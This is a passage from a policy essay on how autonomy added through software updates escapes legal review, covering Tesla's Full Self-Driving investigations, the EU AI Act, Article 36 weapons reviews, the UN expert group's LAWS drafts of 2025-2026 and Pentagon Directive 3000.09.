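
In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving in about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million cars, based on 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua article reposted by Sina Auto as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Incidents continued over the following year, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

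On 19 June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver was reportedly using a driver-assistance system. NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 involving Teslas and such systems since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the agency was reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's Robotaxis of speeding in active school zones, and puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

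An investigation does not prove a defect, and 58 reports from 2.88 million cars do not show how often the software fails, since nobody has to report that a car ran a red light if it hit nothing. The software can also change during an investigation, as when Tesla released an update in the same week that NHTSA opened the 2025 evaluation. Investigators must therefore find out which version was running in each incident and whether any fault in it remains in the current version.

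### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies more generally, to any AI system it classes as high-risk. The provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". A change after sale is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the provider described them in advance, an exception similar to the FDA's change plan.

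The Act also places the provider's legal duties on anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as a hospital. A similar rule for drones would at least establish who has to assess a change when the manufacturer, software supplier and user can all alter the drone's behaviour.

But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves cars mainly to vehicle approval law. Its high-risk duties have not started, and an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in regulated products, which would usually include a surgical robot. Most systems in use before the relevant date will come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An update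 could therefore bring an old system under the duties, which gives its provider a reason to describe the update as minor.

### Approval before installation and correction after harm

| Rule | What leads to an outside check | What the change is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| US medical clearance | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | The last cleared version |
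| FDA change plan | A significant change outside the plan, or one that fails its tests | The plan and its pass marks |
| UN Regulation 156 | An effect on a type approval | The vehicle as approved |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or intended purpose | The original assessment |
| US road-safety law | Crashes, complaints or other signs of a defect | No approved version exists |

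Under the first four rules, the maker is usually the first to judge whether a change needs outside attention. None of the five rules requires anyone to count the tasks that have moved from a person to the machine, although a large enough transfer would probably meet several of the tests.

The Tesla recall is evidence for reviewing updates before release. It came eight years after Autosteer was introduced and more than two years after NHTSA began investigating, and by then people had died. An official reviewing Autosteer in 2015 could have asked how the car would keep its driver attentive. But the 737 MAX showed that regulators can approve a system without asking such questions, and Lee and colleagues' figures suggest that medical clearances often rest on little clinical evidence.

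Correcting software after it causes harm also has advantages. Tesla could send the remedy to two million cars without a visit to a workshop, and ordinary driving exposes faults that test drivers never encounter. Approval also takes time, and at the end of 2025, three years after the wide North American release, drivers in most of Europe were still waiting for permission to use Full Self-Driving. Whether that delay led to more deaths or fewer depends on whether the software prevents more crashes than it causes. Tesla's published crash rates are not enough to tell, because they compare its cars with older ones driven on different roads.

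Correction also depends on someone learning of the harm. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which driver assistance was active shortly before impact. Without these reports, investigators could not have connected crashes in different states with the same software. Few armed forces publish anything comparable about their drones. A surgeon can stop using a robot after one bad operation, and a carmaker can withdraw a bad release, but neither can undo an injury. The case for checking updates before use is therefore strongest when a single failure can kill and the people at risk, like the woman in Katy, never agreed to use the machine.

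## Article 36 and the review of modified weapons

Weapons have no international regulator, so each state has to check its own. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of international armed conflicts, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or by any other international law that binds that state.

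Article 36 is a single sentence that does not define "new" or mention modifications. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that the drafters left the key terms undefined and that states and scholars disagree considerably about them. If a drone gains autonomy through updates, the legal duty to review it again depends mainly on whether the updated drone is "new".

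### Who has to review, and what

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey, whose companies make the Switchblade, the Harpy and the Kargu respectively, are not. At least 13 of the 24 loitering munitions in Bode and Watts's catalogue come from these three countries. A party that buys one of these weapons must still review it. According to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the buyer cannot simply rely on the seller's opinion or on another state's review. Buchan adds that the buyer may use the weapon in ways its maker never considered.

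Article 36 covers weapons and the means and methods of warfare. A weapon includes its integral parts, so the Netherlands and Switzerland consider a missile's targeting sensor when they review the missile. A *means* of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan includes in this category software that only suggests targets to people, such as Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza to mark suspected members of armed groups. A *method* of warfare is the general way a force uses its weapons, for example in swarms of AI-enabled drones.

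These categories affect which updates need a review. Software that marks trucks on a drone operator's screen is part of a weapon or a means of warfare. A program that coordinates several armed drones may introduce a new method, even if each drone carries the same charge as before. Buchan does not count an aircraft's navigation software as a means of warfare, so on his account a kit that keeps a reconnaissance drone on course under jamming would need no review. In a munition, the same software might be an integral part of the weapon.

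US practice is narrower, covering only weapons and weapon systems. The US Army's 1979 regulation limited the term "weapon system" to components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect". A recognition model might not meet that definition, because it causes injury only when another component acts on its output.

The four stages in Article 36 run from the first study of a weapon to its entry into service. Buchan expects a light review during the study, a more thorough one during development, and a shorter one before adoption if the weapon has already passed. None of the four stages obviously describes a weapon that soldiers have used for two years. The ICRC nevertheless applies the article to such weapons, and recommends that states review a "technical modification or a field modification" at the earliest stage, while the change is still a proposal.

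### The law that a reviewer applies

A reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as with lasers designed to blind people permanently. If not, the reviewer turns to the general rules, which forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The reviewer also considers human rights law and other rules that bind the state.

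The ICRC says reviewers should also consider the Martens clause, which refers to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". On this view, a reviewer could reject a weapon that selects people as targets even if no other rule forbids it. Buchan disagrees because he finds that state practice supports using the clause only to help interpret other rules.

A software update rarely changes the warhead, so the first review's findings on injuries and environmental damage usually remain valid. Reviewers must reconsider targeting, above all whether people can still direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects. The second review can therefore be much shorter than the first if the reviewers kept good records. The ICRC recommends an archive partly because it helps reviewers assess modified versions of weapons already reviewed. In 2006 it knew of two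 states, Australia and the United States, whose review rules required permanent files.

### Normal or expected use

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. According to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, a state does not have to foresee or analyse every possible misuse. Almost any weapon can be misused, as when a soldier aims an accurate rifle at a civilian, so hardly any would pass if states had to rule out all misuse.

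Expected use depends on tactics and rules of engagement as well as on design. Suppose a reviewer approved the truck-following drone on the understanding that its pilot would watch the truck until impact. If crews later face heavy jamming and routinely let the drone dive without a link, the expected use has changed although the software has not. A reviewer may also reasonably leave out a function that the maker installed but locked, because nobody is expected to use it. The approval then does not cover the drone once someone unlocks that function.

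Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle armed with a machine gun. It distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that reflects these limits. For AI weapons that experts cannot adequately explain or predict, Buchan suggests stricter conditions, such as purely defensive use or direct human control at all times. The ICRC recommends that armed forces write such conditions into their rules of engagement or operating procedures.

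A condition can also help to detect a later change. If the approval requires direct human control throughout an attack, an update that lets the drone finish its dive without a link to its operator would breach that condition. The force would have to return to the reviewer, whether or not the updated drone counts as "new". This works only if the people who install the update know about the condition. According to a report that Buchan quotes, participants at a 2023 expert meeting wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions of an approval, because that would help them recognise when a further review was necessary.

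### When an updated weapon counts as new

The ICRC guide lists two kinds of modified weapon that need a review: an existing weapon modified in a way that "alters its function", and a weapon that has already passed a review and "is subsequently modified". Read literally, the second category has no threshold. Even a new map display would require another review of a weapon that had passed one, while an unreviewed weapon would need a review only if its function changed. The ICRC probably did not intend this difference, but lawyers can cite the guide for either a low threshold or a higher one.

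National rules, most of them quoted by the ICRC or Buchan, also set different thresholds.

| Rule | What calls for another review |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1994 | Modification of a weapon by the Air Force |
| Belgium, 2002 | New relevant information |
| Norway, 2003 | A significant change in circumstances |
| Britain, 2016 | Any change in a system's use or capability |
| US Army | A substantial change in intended use or effects |
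| Australia, 2024 | For autonomous weapons, review continues during service |

The tests can give different results for the same update, such as the one that lets the drone find a truck again after losing it behind trees. Under the British test, the drone has a new capability and needs a review. Under the US Army's test, a project manager could argue that the drone still has the same explosive effect and the same purpose, which is to destroy the truck that the soldier chose. A lawyer could reply that the drone may now hit a different truck, which is a change in effect, but would have to show that the change was substantial.

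The Australian approach is the most demanding of these, but only for autonomous weapons. If a soldier still selects every target, the drone may not qualify as autonomous, and Australia's promise to review it throughout its service would then not apply. An earlier instruction, from 2005, could cover some of these cases because it required vetting of any proposed field modification. That would include a unit attaching a guidance module to its drones, and arguably one installing new software.

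The British test is broad enough to cover changes to settings. A unit that lowers the score at which its drones act without an operator's approval changes how the system is used. But a ministry could hardly send every such change to a lawyer, so officials who apply the test probably have an unwritten threshold for legal review.

The ICRC guide also recommends a new review when evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, even if the weapon has already been bought and has not been modified. Belgium's rule has a similar effect. For example, the video of a Lancet that turned away from an armoured vehicle and hit a pile of debris would be relevant evidence about its tracking. Such reviews could be useful for software, because ordinary use may reveal a change that nobody noticed in the release notes.

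All these rules depend on someone asking for a review. The ICRC recommends requiring whoever is responsible for modifying a weapon to submit the change. In 2006 it knew of two countries, Norway and Sweden, where the reviewers could also start a review themselves. Where reviewers lack that power, a low legal threshold may have little effect, because a supplier that considers its update routine maintenance has no reason to contact them.

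### Which version to compare

"Change" also implies a comparison with an earlier version, but the ICRC guide does not specify which one. Suppose a state reviewed a target-lock module that took over for the last 400 metres of a flight, and four updates each added another 400 metres. The fourth update would add 400 metres compared with the previous version, but 1,600 metres compared with the version the state reviewed.

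The last update increases the range by only a quarter over the previous release, but the range and the possible time without a link are now both five times as long as in the reviewed baseline. A reviewer could find the update immaterial on the first comparison and material on the second. American medical guidance and UN Regulation 156 avoid this problem by comparing a product with the last version that officials approved. A state could adopt the same rule for weapons without changing Article 36.

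### Material change or review throughout service

Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes new when it undergoes a "material change", which reviewers have to judge case by case. He says a new review is necessary if a state modifies software that defends its own networks so that the software can also attack an enemy's. He sees no need for one if a state makes an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel, because this does not materially change the drone's functions. He concludes that states do not need to review AI weapons continuously.

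He contrasts this with Australia's approach and with *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), in which Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders favour reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their lives.

The wording of Article 36 supports Buchan, since the article applies to "new" weapons and the last stage it lists is adoption. If its drafters had wanted permanent supervision of weapons in service, they could have said so. But the article's purpose is a good argument for the other side, because a review meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield cannot do so if the weapon soldiers use differs in important ways from the one lawyers examined.

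Fully reviewing every update would also take a great deal of work. If the US Navy's mine-hunting drones can receive a new recognition model every 12 days, reviewing each one fully would mean about 30 legal reviews a year for one type of drone, and most would find nothing. Few armed forces have enough lawyers who also understand test results for trained models, and Buchan stresses that reviewers need a good grasp of the technology.

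A material-change test still requires someone to look at every update to decide whether it is material. For a retrained model, that means comparing its errors with the old model's. Both approaches therefore require some examination of every release, and they differ mainly in how thorough that examination must be when the change looks small.

Autonomy creep falls between Buchan's two examples. Few people would dispute that software that begins attacking foreign networks has changed materially, or that a lighter airframe has not. The retrained model that cut the operator's time for checking a target from 30 seconds to 18 is harder to classify because the weapon still performs the same functions. Buchan's article does not discuss this kind of change, but his test could cover it if reviewers counted the operator's work as part of how the weapon functions.

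*Legal Reviews of In Situ Learning in Autonomous Weapons* (2023), by Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad, examines weapons that learn in use. Learning on the battlefield greatly complicates a review because the weapon may later behave differently from how it did when the reviewer tested it. There is also no software release to submit for review. A material-change test could still apply in principle, but someone would have to keep measuring the weapon's behaviour to detect a material change, which is already a form of continuous review.

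Buchan recognises part of this problem. He warns that a learning system may develop new behaviour that breaks the law, and that even comprehensive testing has limits. His main remedy is to restrict where and how soldiers may use the system, or to keep it off the battlefield if no restriction is adequate. That may be enough for a weapon that learns within narrow limits. For ordinary updates, where a person decides to install each release, his test is workable if somebody is responsible for sending the release to reviewers and the reviewers compare it with the version already reviewed.

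### How few states are known to review weapons

Many parties to the protocol may not review even entirely new weapons. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct legal reviews, and names the United States and Israel as the only states outside the protocol known to do so. If the estimate includes both, at most 17 of the more than 170 parties were known to conduct reviews, or about one in ten.

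Some states may conduct reviews without telling anyone, so the true number could be higher. The known number has grown since 2006, when the ICRC had received documents on review procedures from only six states: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Britain and France had told it that they conducted reviews but had not provided their instructions. Sweden and the United States set up their systems in 1974, three years before the protocol existed.

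A state may meet its obligations without a permanent committee. According to Buchan, a single official or a commander with a legal adviser can conduct a review. He doubts this would be adequate for complicated AI systems, because a commander at the front may have no access to technical experts. A unit that receives new drone software during a battle would have the same problem.

Reviews tend to be secret because they describe what a weapon can do and where it fails. Buchan notes that this secrecy makes outsiders doubt whether states conduct rigorous reviews, or any at all. But the ICRC guide cites a 2001 presentation by W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, who said that most American review reports were unclassified and available under freedom-of-information law. Sweden's reports were also subject to its law on public access.

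The protocol requires parties to share their review procedures with one another, but not their findings. An outsider may therefore learn that a state has a rule for modified weapons but be unable to check whether the state applied it to a particular update. A state could publish the number of updates it reviewed and rejected without revealing any weapon's weaknesses.

### The dispute over customary law

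Customary law consists of practices that states generally follow and regard as legally required, and it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. If Article 36 reflected customary law, the United States, Israel and Turkey would have to review their weapons too. Those who think it does cite the protocol's wide membership and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a treaty that already dealt with assessing future weapons.

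Buchan sees two problems: most parties do not seem to follow the rule, and the non-parties that conduct reviews do not accept a legal duty to do so. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has said it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel has called reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but has not described them as a customary obligation.

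Another argument relies on the Geneva Conventions of 1949, whose first article obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the laws of war. The ICRC derives a duty to review weapons from this article, and Buchan agrees that a state must check a new weapon before fielding it. He considers this duty narrower than Article 36, because it covers only the laws of war and does not require a check during study or development. The difference is small for software updates, because a check before installation would come in time and the questions an update raises are mostly about the laws of war.

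### "Existing LAWS" in the December 2025 draft

The UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) tried to deal with modifications explicitly in its draft of 18 December 2025, which included two clauses on legal review. The first asked states to review LAWS during their study, development, acquisition or adoption. The second asked them to review "any further development of, or modifications to, existing LAWS" that had a "significant impact" on how the systems identify, select and engage targets, or on their anticipated effects.

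The second clause improves on Article 36 because it mentions modifications and the functions that matter most. But it applies only to existing LAWS. A remotely operated drone is not yet a LAWS when its maker prepares the update that will make it one, so the clause, read literally, does not cover that update.

The first clause may cover the update instead, since writing it could count as developing a LAWS and installing it as adopting one. This is probably the better reading, because otherwise a state could avoid review by building every autonomous weapon from a remotely operated one. But it leads to a review only if someone recognises that the update turns the weapon into a LAWS. If an operator still taps "approve" on each target, a state can argue that the updated drone is not a LAWS and that neither clause applies.

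Neither clause covers updates made before a weapon becomes a LAWS. Consider a drone that first learns to track a truck, then to find it again, then to mark other trucks, and finally to attack the best match by itself. The first three updates modify a weapon that is not a LAWS before or after the change. Article 36 covers all weapons, so it still applies to these updates in states that are parties, but those states have to decide what "new" means without help from the UN text. A government could cite that text to argue that modifications to other weapons do not need review.

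The draft also used "should" for both clauses. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reports on an online consultation that the group's chair held with observers in January. Critics objected that the draft presented legal reviews as a recommendation and pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously.

### The debate of September 2026

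By the group's last session, the wording had become stronger in one respect, since it now said that states "must" conduct reviews, although only in accordance with their own legal obligations. The UN's automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the debate on 2 September about the clause on modifications, which some delegations had proposed deleting. Spain, Peru and Panama wanted to keep it, and Spain called it a safeguard.

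Britain suggested applying the clause to changes with a "material impact", because lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with that standard. That threshold is higher than the one in Britain's own published test, which covers any change in use or capability. Britain may apply its own test less strictly than its wording suggests, or it may have proposed a weaker rule for others to reach agreement.

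Ukraine, which was updating its drones faster than almost any other country, firmly defended the clause. Its delegate rejected the argument that the two clauses were essentially identical, saying that one dealt with new systems and the other with modified ones. Ukraine would accept different wording if it preserved the distinction between existing and new "AI capabilities". This phrase could solve the problem with "existing LAWS", because a rule written in those terms would cover a drone that receives a new AI capability after years in service, without anyone having to decide whether the drone was already autonomous.

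Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed reviews of modifications to ensure "continued" compliance, which would emphasise that the duty lasts throughout a system's life. They also wanted the clause to refer to all international law, as the first clause did, not only the laws of war. In another paragraph, they suggested asking states to keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a system had worked. Such logs would help a reviewer discover that an update had changed the operator's role.

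The next day, the chair presented a revised draft. According to the UN transcript, he now used "material" throughout because "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous. He had also reworded the paragraph on legal reviews to reflect states' differing obligations, but kept its sub-paragraphs.

### What survived in the final report

The paragraph on legal reviews was still in the text on 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, when Turkey referred to it as paragraph 37 and listed it among those that used "must". Turkey stated for the record that such paragraphs reflected only existing obligations, and that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It also denied that accepting the text made these rules customary law. On Turkey's reading, "must" would add no new obligation for a country outside the protocol.

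Turkey's statement, in the UN transcript, does not mention the clause on modifications. The chair did not mention it either when he summarised the adopted report for the Preparatory Committee a week later, referring more generally to measures "at various stages of the life cycle". The two accounts therefore confirm that the report has a provision on legal reviews, but not whether it still asks for a review after a modification. Several other provisions were dropped in the last week, and Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down".

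The chair also explained on 4 September that the characterisation of LAWS does not depend on a system's original purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but not adopted them. A maker therefore cannot keep an updated drone outside the characterisation by pointing out that it was originally designed for remote control.

The chair made a similar distinction for weapons whose users choose a "specific group of targets". He said the phrase means a group that people have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, not a class of objects from which the machine chooses. Under his reading, changing a drone's settings from "these four vehicles" to "any vehicle of this type" could therefore turn it into a LAWS, even if the code stayed the same.

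### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse its text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide what forms human control should take, according to the United Nations transcript.

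Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported broad support for a treaty. But a consensus decision requires every party present to agree. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a negotiating mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

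On 20 November the conference decided that the expert group should continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be legally binding, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports. Delegations could use the two extra years to replace "existing LAWS" with wording that covers weapons that are becoming autonomous.

If NORDA Dynamics keeps releasing a version of its Underdog module about every four months, it will produce around six more by the end of 2028. Ukraine, as a party to Additional Protocol I, will have to decide under Article 36 which of them count as new weapons. States outside the protocol will rely on their own policies, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets approval rules for upgraded weapons.

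## United States approval rules for upgraded weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons. It classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon itself selects the target. Three senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, before development and again before fielding. An upgrade can move a weapon into another category, so someone has to classify upgraded weapons again.

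The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest version of the directive whose wording is known. It replaced the 2012 original and covers armed platforms that people operate remotely. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones.

### Whether the 2023 text still applies

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In late July, Tan (2026) still treated the update as pending in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Public accounts do not establish whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a newer version may already be in force.

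Congress may know more, because the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would write the existing review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft, which also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

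### Three categories

| Category in the 2023 text | Who selects the target | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects individual targets or a specific group of them | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects, and an operator can step in and stop it | Needed, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon selects, and no operator needs to be able to stop it | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

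A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, determine when to fire and steer itself into the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design leaves people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The deputy secretary of defence can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but not the legal review.

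The defensive exemptions cover supervised weapons that protect staffed bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed uncrewed vehicles. The targets must be objects, such as incoming missiles. Jamming an enemy drone's radio is an example of the non-lethal, non-kinetic force in the last row.

The directive exempts some equipment, including cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator guides by hand. An unarmed reconnaissance drone can therefore gain any amount of autonomy without coming under the directive. This exemption covers a Puma fitted with AeroVironment's kits as long as the aircraft is unarmed.

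### One drone through the categories

Suppose the truck-following drone carries an explosive charge and the US Army upgrades it four times.

| Version | What happens | Likely category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The soldier flies the drone into a truck by hand | Outside the directive | No |
| 2 | The soldier taps a truck, and the drone follows it and dives | Semi-autonomous | No |
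| 3 | The drone can also find the truck again after losing it behind trees | Semi-autonomous, under suitable tactics | No |
| 4 | The soldier marks a convoy of four trucks, and the drone picks which one to hit | Semi-autonomous | No |
| 5 | The soldier draws a box on the map, and the drone attacks any military truck inside it | Autonomous, on the better reading | Yes |

Whether Version 3 counts as semi-autonomous depends on how soldiers use the drone. The directive allows munitions that lock on after launch to count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view. This is easy on an empty road but hard on a busy one. If crews start flying the drone over towns, it may no longer qualify, even if its software hasn't changed.

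In version 4, the drone chooses among a group of targets that the soldier has already selected. The directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to prioritise selected targets.

Whether version 5 needs a senior review depends on the word "selected". The directive defines target selection as determining that an individual target or a specific group of targets is to be engaged. The better reading is that the soldier has described a class and the drone selects from it. The chair of the UN expert group read similar words the same way in September 2026, though his reading does not bind the Pentagon. An official who wanted to avoid a senior review could argue that the soldier selected a group, all military trucks in the box. But then any class of object in any area would be a group, and the word "specific" would add almost nothing. The Harpy would also be semi-autonomous, because its operator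 sets a search area and the radar frequencies to look for.

Specialists have complained about the word "select" for years. Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, told the Future of Life Institute that "we don't really know what 'select' means here" and asked whether it meant "detect". The Council on Foreign Relations treated selection as the key difference, and concluded that a loitering munition waiting to attack a target that a person had already designated did not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Tan doubts that the categories remain valid when weapons deal with different kinds of target group.

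Changing what the drone does when it loses its link may not affect its category either. If it continues towards the truck that the soldier selected, it remains semi-autonomous, even though nobody can call off the strike. It would become autonomous only if it picked a new target after losing the link.

### What the directive requires after a change

A weapon that has passed the senior review needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face come to differ substantially from those of the approved version. Officials have to compare the updated weapon with the approved version, so a series of small updates can add up to a substantial difference.

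This protection is missing where autonomy creep usually begins. Versions 2, 3 and 4 of the drone never had a senior review, so there is no approved version to compare them with. The first relevant comparison is with the definition of an autonomous weapon, which the drone does not meet until version 5.

A separate testing rule applies to semi-autonomous weapons too. After a weapon's initial operational test, any change must go through verification and testing. Developers repeat earlier tests on the new software, a process called regression testing, to make sure that critical safety features still work. They must also identify any new operating states and any new ways the weapon can switch between states.

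For example, the drone might have four states: searching, tracking, diving and returning. In version 2, only the soldier's tap moves it from searching to tracking. If an update lets the drone make that move itself, comparing the two versions should reveal the new transition, even if the release notes list only "improved tracking". The Pentagon's operational test office can then order a new test of the whole weapon. This rule is one of the few in any of the regimes that could detect a task passing from operator to machine, because it covers what starts each step.

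The Congressional Research Service says a weapon needs new testing if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. But retraining a model often doesn't change the operating states. For example, a drone using the model that cut the operator's checking time from 30 seconds to 18 would still search, propose a target, wait for an answer and dive, so comparing its states before and after the update would not reveal the change.

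### Yearly software and two approvals

The Pentagon tied its senior review to two decisions, whether to develop a weapon and whether to field it. But software for a weapon already in service may never go through a stage called formal development. Since 2020 the Pentagon has had a separate acquisition route for software, which generally requires programmes to deliver new capability at least once a year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred route for weapon software in March 2025.

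A drone in service for 15 years could receive at least 15 software deliveries under this schedule. An autonomous drone would have one fielding approval at the beginning, and later ones only if officials judged a change substantial. A semi-autonomous drone might have no fielding approval at all.

The F-35 fighter has a pilot on board, but its software problems are a useful warning about testing at this speed. Its managers planned a new software increment every six months. In its report for fiscal year 2020, the operational test office found that they could not keep to this schedule, and that changes meant to add functions or fix faults often made the software unstable or damaged other functions. Test results for one release are therefore weak evidence about the next. The aircraft had 871 open deficiencies, ten of them in the most serious category, though these figures cover hardware as well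 as software and do not measure autonomy.

Frequent software releases need more testing, but the Pentagon's test office may have less money for it. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The office mainly oversees larger programmes, so the military services would still have to test many of the cheap drones they buy.

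Other recent changes favour speed. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November Hegseth issued a memo meant to reform the slow approval of weapons that shoot down drones. Many of those weapons would probably already qualify for the directive's defensive exemptions.

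Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners want Congress to grant it acquisition authorities. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate authorities he already has if Congress does not act. A command that buys drones, uses them and adapts them quickly could fix faults found in the field sooner, but it would also have a strong incentive to classify an upgrade as semi-autonomous.

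However, one provision of Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that followed this rule could not send a new recognition model to drones in service without telling the government. But the supplier would usually be the first to judge whether its change was material, and approval under a contract need not involve anyone who reviews weapons.

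### Ten years without a senior review

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required the senior review. In 2022, when the directive was almost ten years old, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Horowitz also co-authored the automation-bias experiments described earlier.

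Breaking Defense suggested two explanations, that no proposed weapon met the criteria or that the Pentagon had granted waivers. Programme managers may also have kept their weapons semi-autonomous to avoid the review. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. That belief could have discouraged developers from proposing such weapons, in which case the review requirement influenced designs even though no one conducted a review. It could equally have encouraged developers to describe borderline weapons as semi-autonomous.

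The 2023 revision created a working group to support the senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The group can advise on whether a weapon needs a senior review, which should help with cases like version 5, but outsiders can't tell how often it has done so. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss its reviews nine months after the revision. The outlet's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that it was still disclosing little in June 2026.

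### Whether testing and command responsibility are enough

Defenders of the system stress that the senior review is an extra check. Lawfare explains that the directive neither bans nor permits any particular weapon, and that a weapon must pass the department's regular process regardless. Semi-autonomous weapons must meet the same testing rules as autonomous ones. Commanders and operators must use both kinds with appropriate care and follow the law of war, so a person remains responsible for each attack.

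There is also a practical argument against reviewing more updates. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of war, warns against "chasing phantom concerns" and notes that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon already covers ordinary systems that have existed for decades. If three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to approve every tracking update, they would have little time for weapons that select their own targets, and soldiers facing a new kind of jamming would wait longer for a fix.

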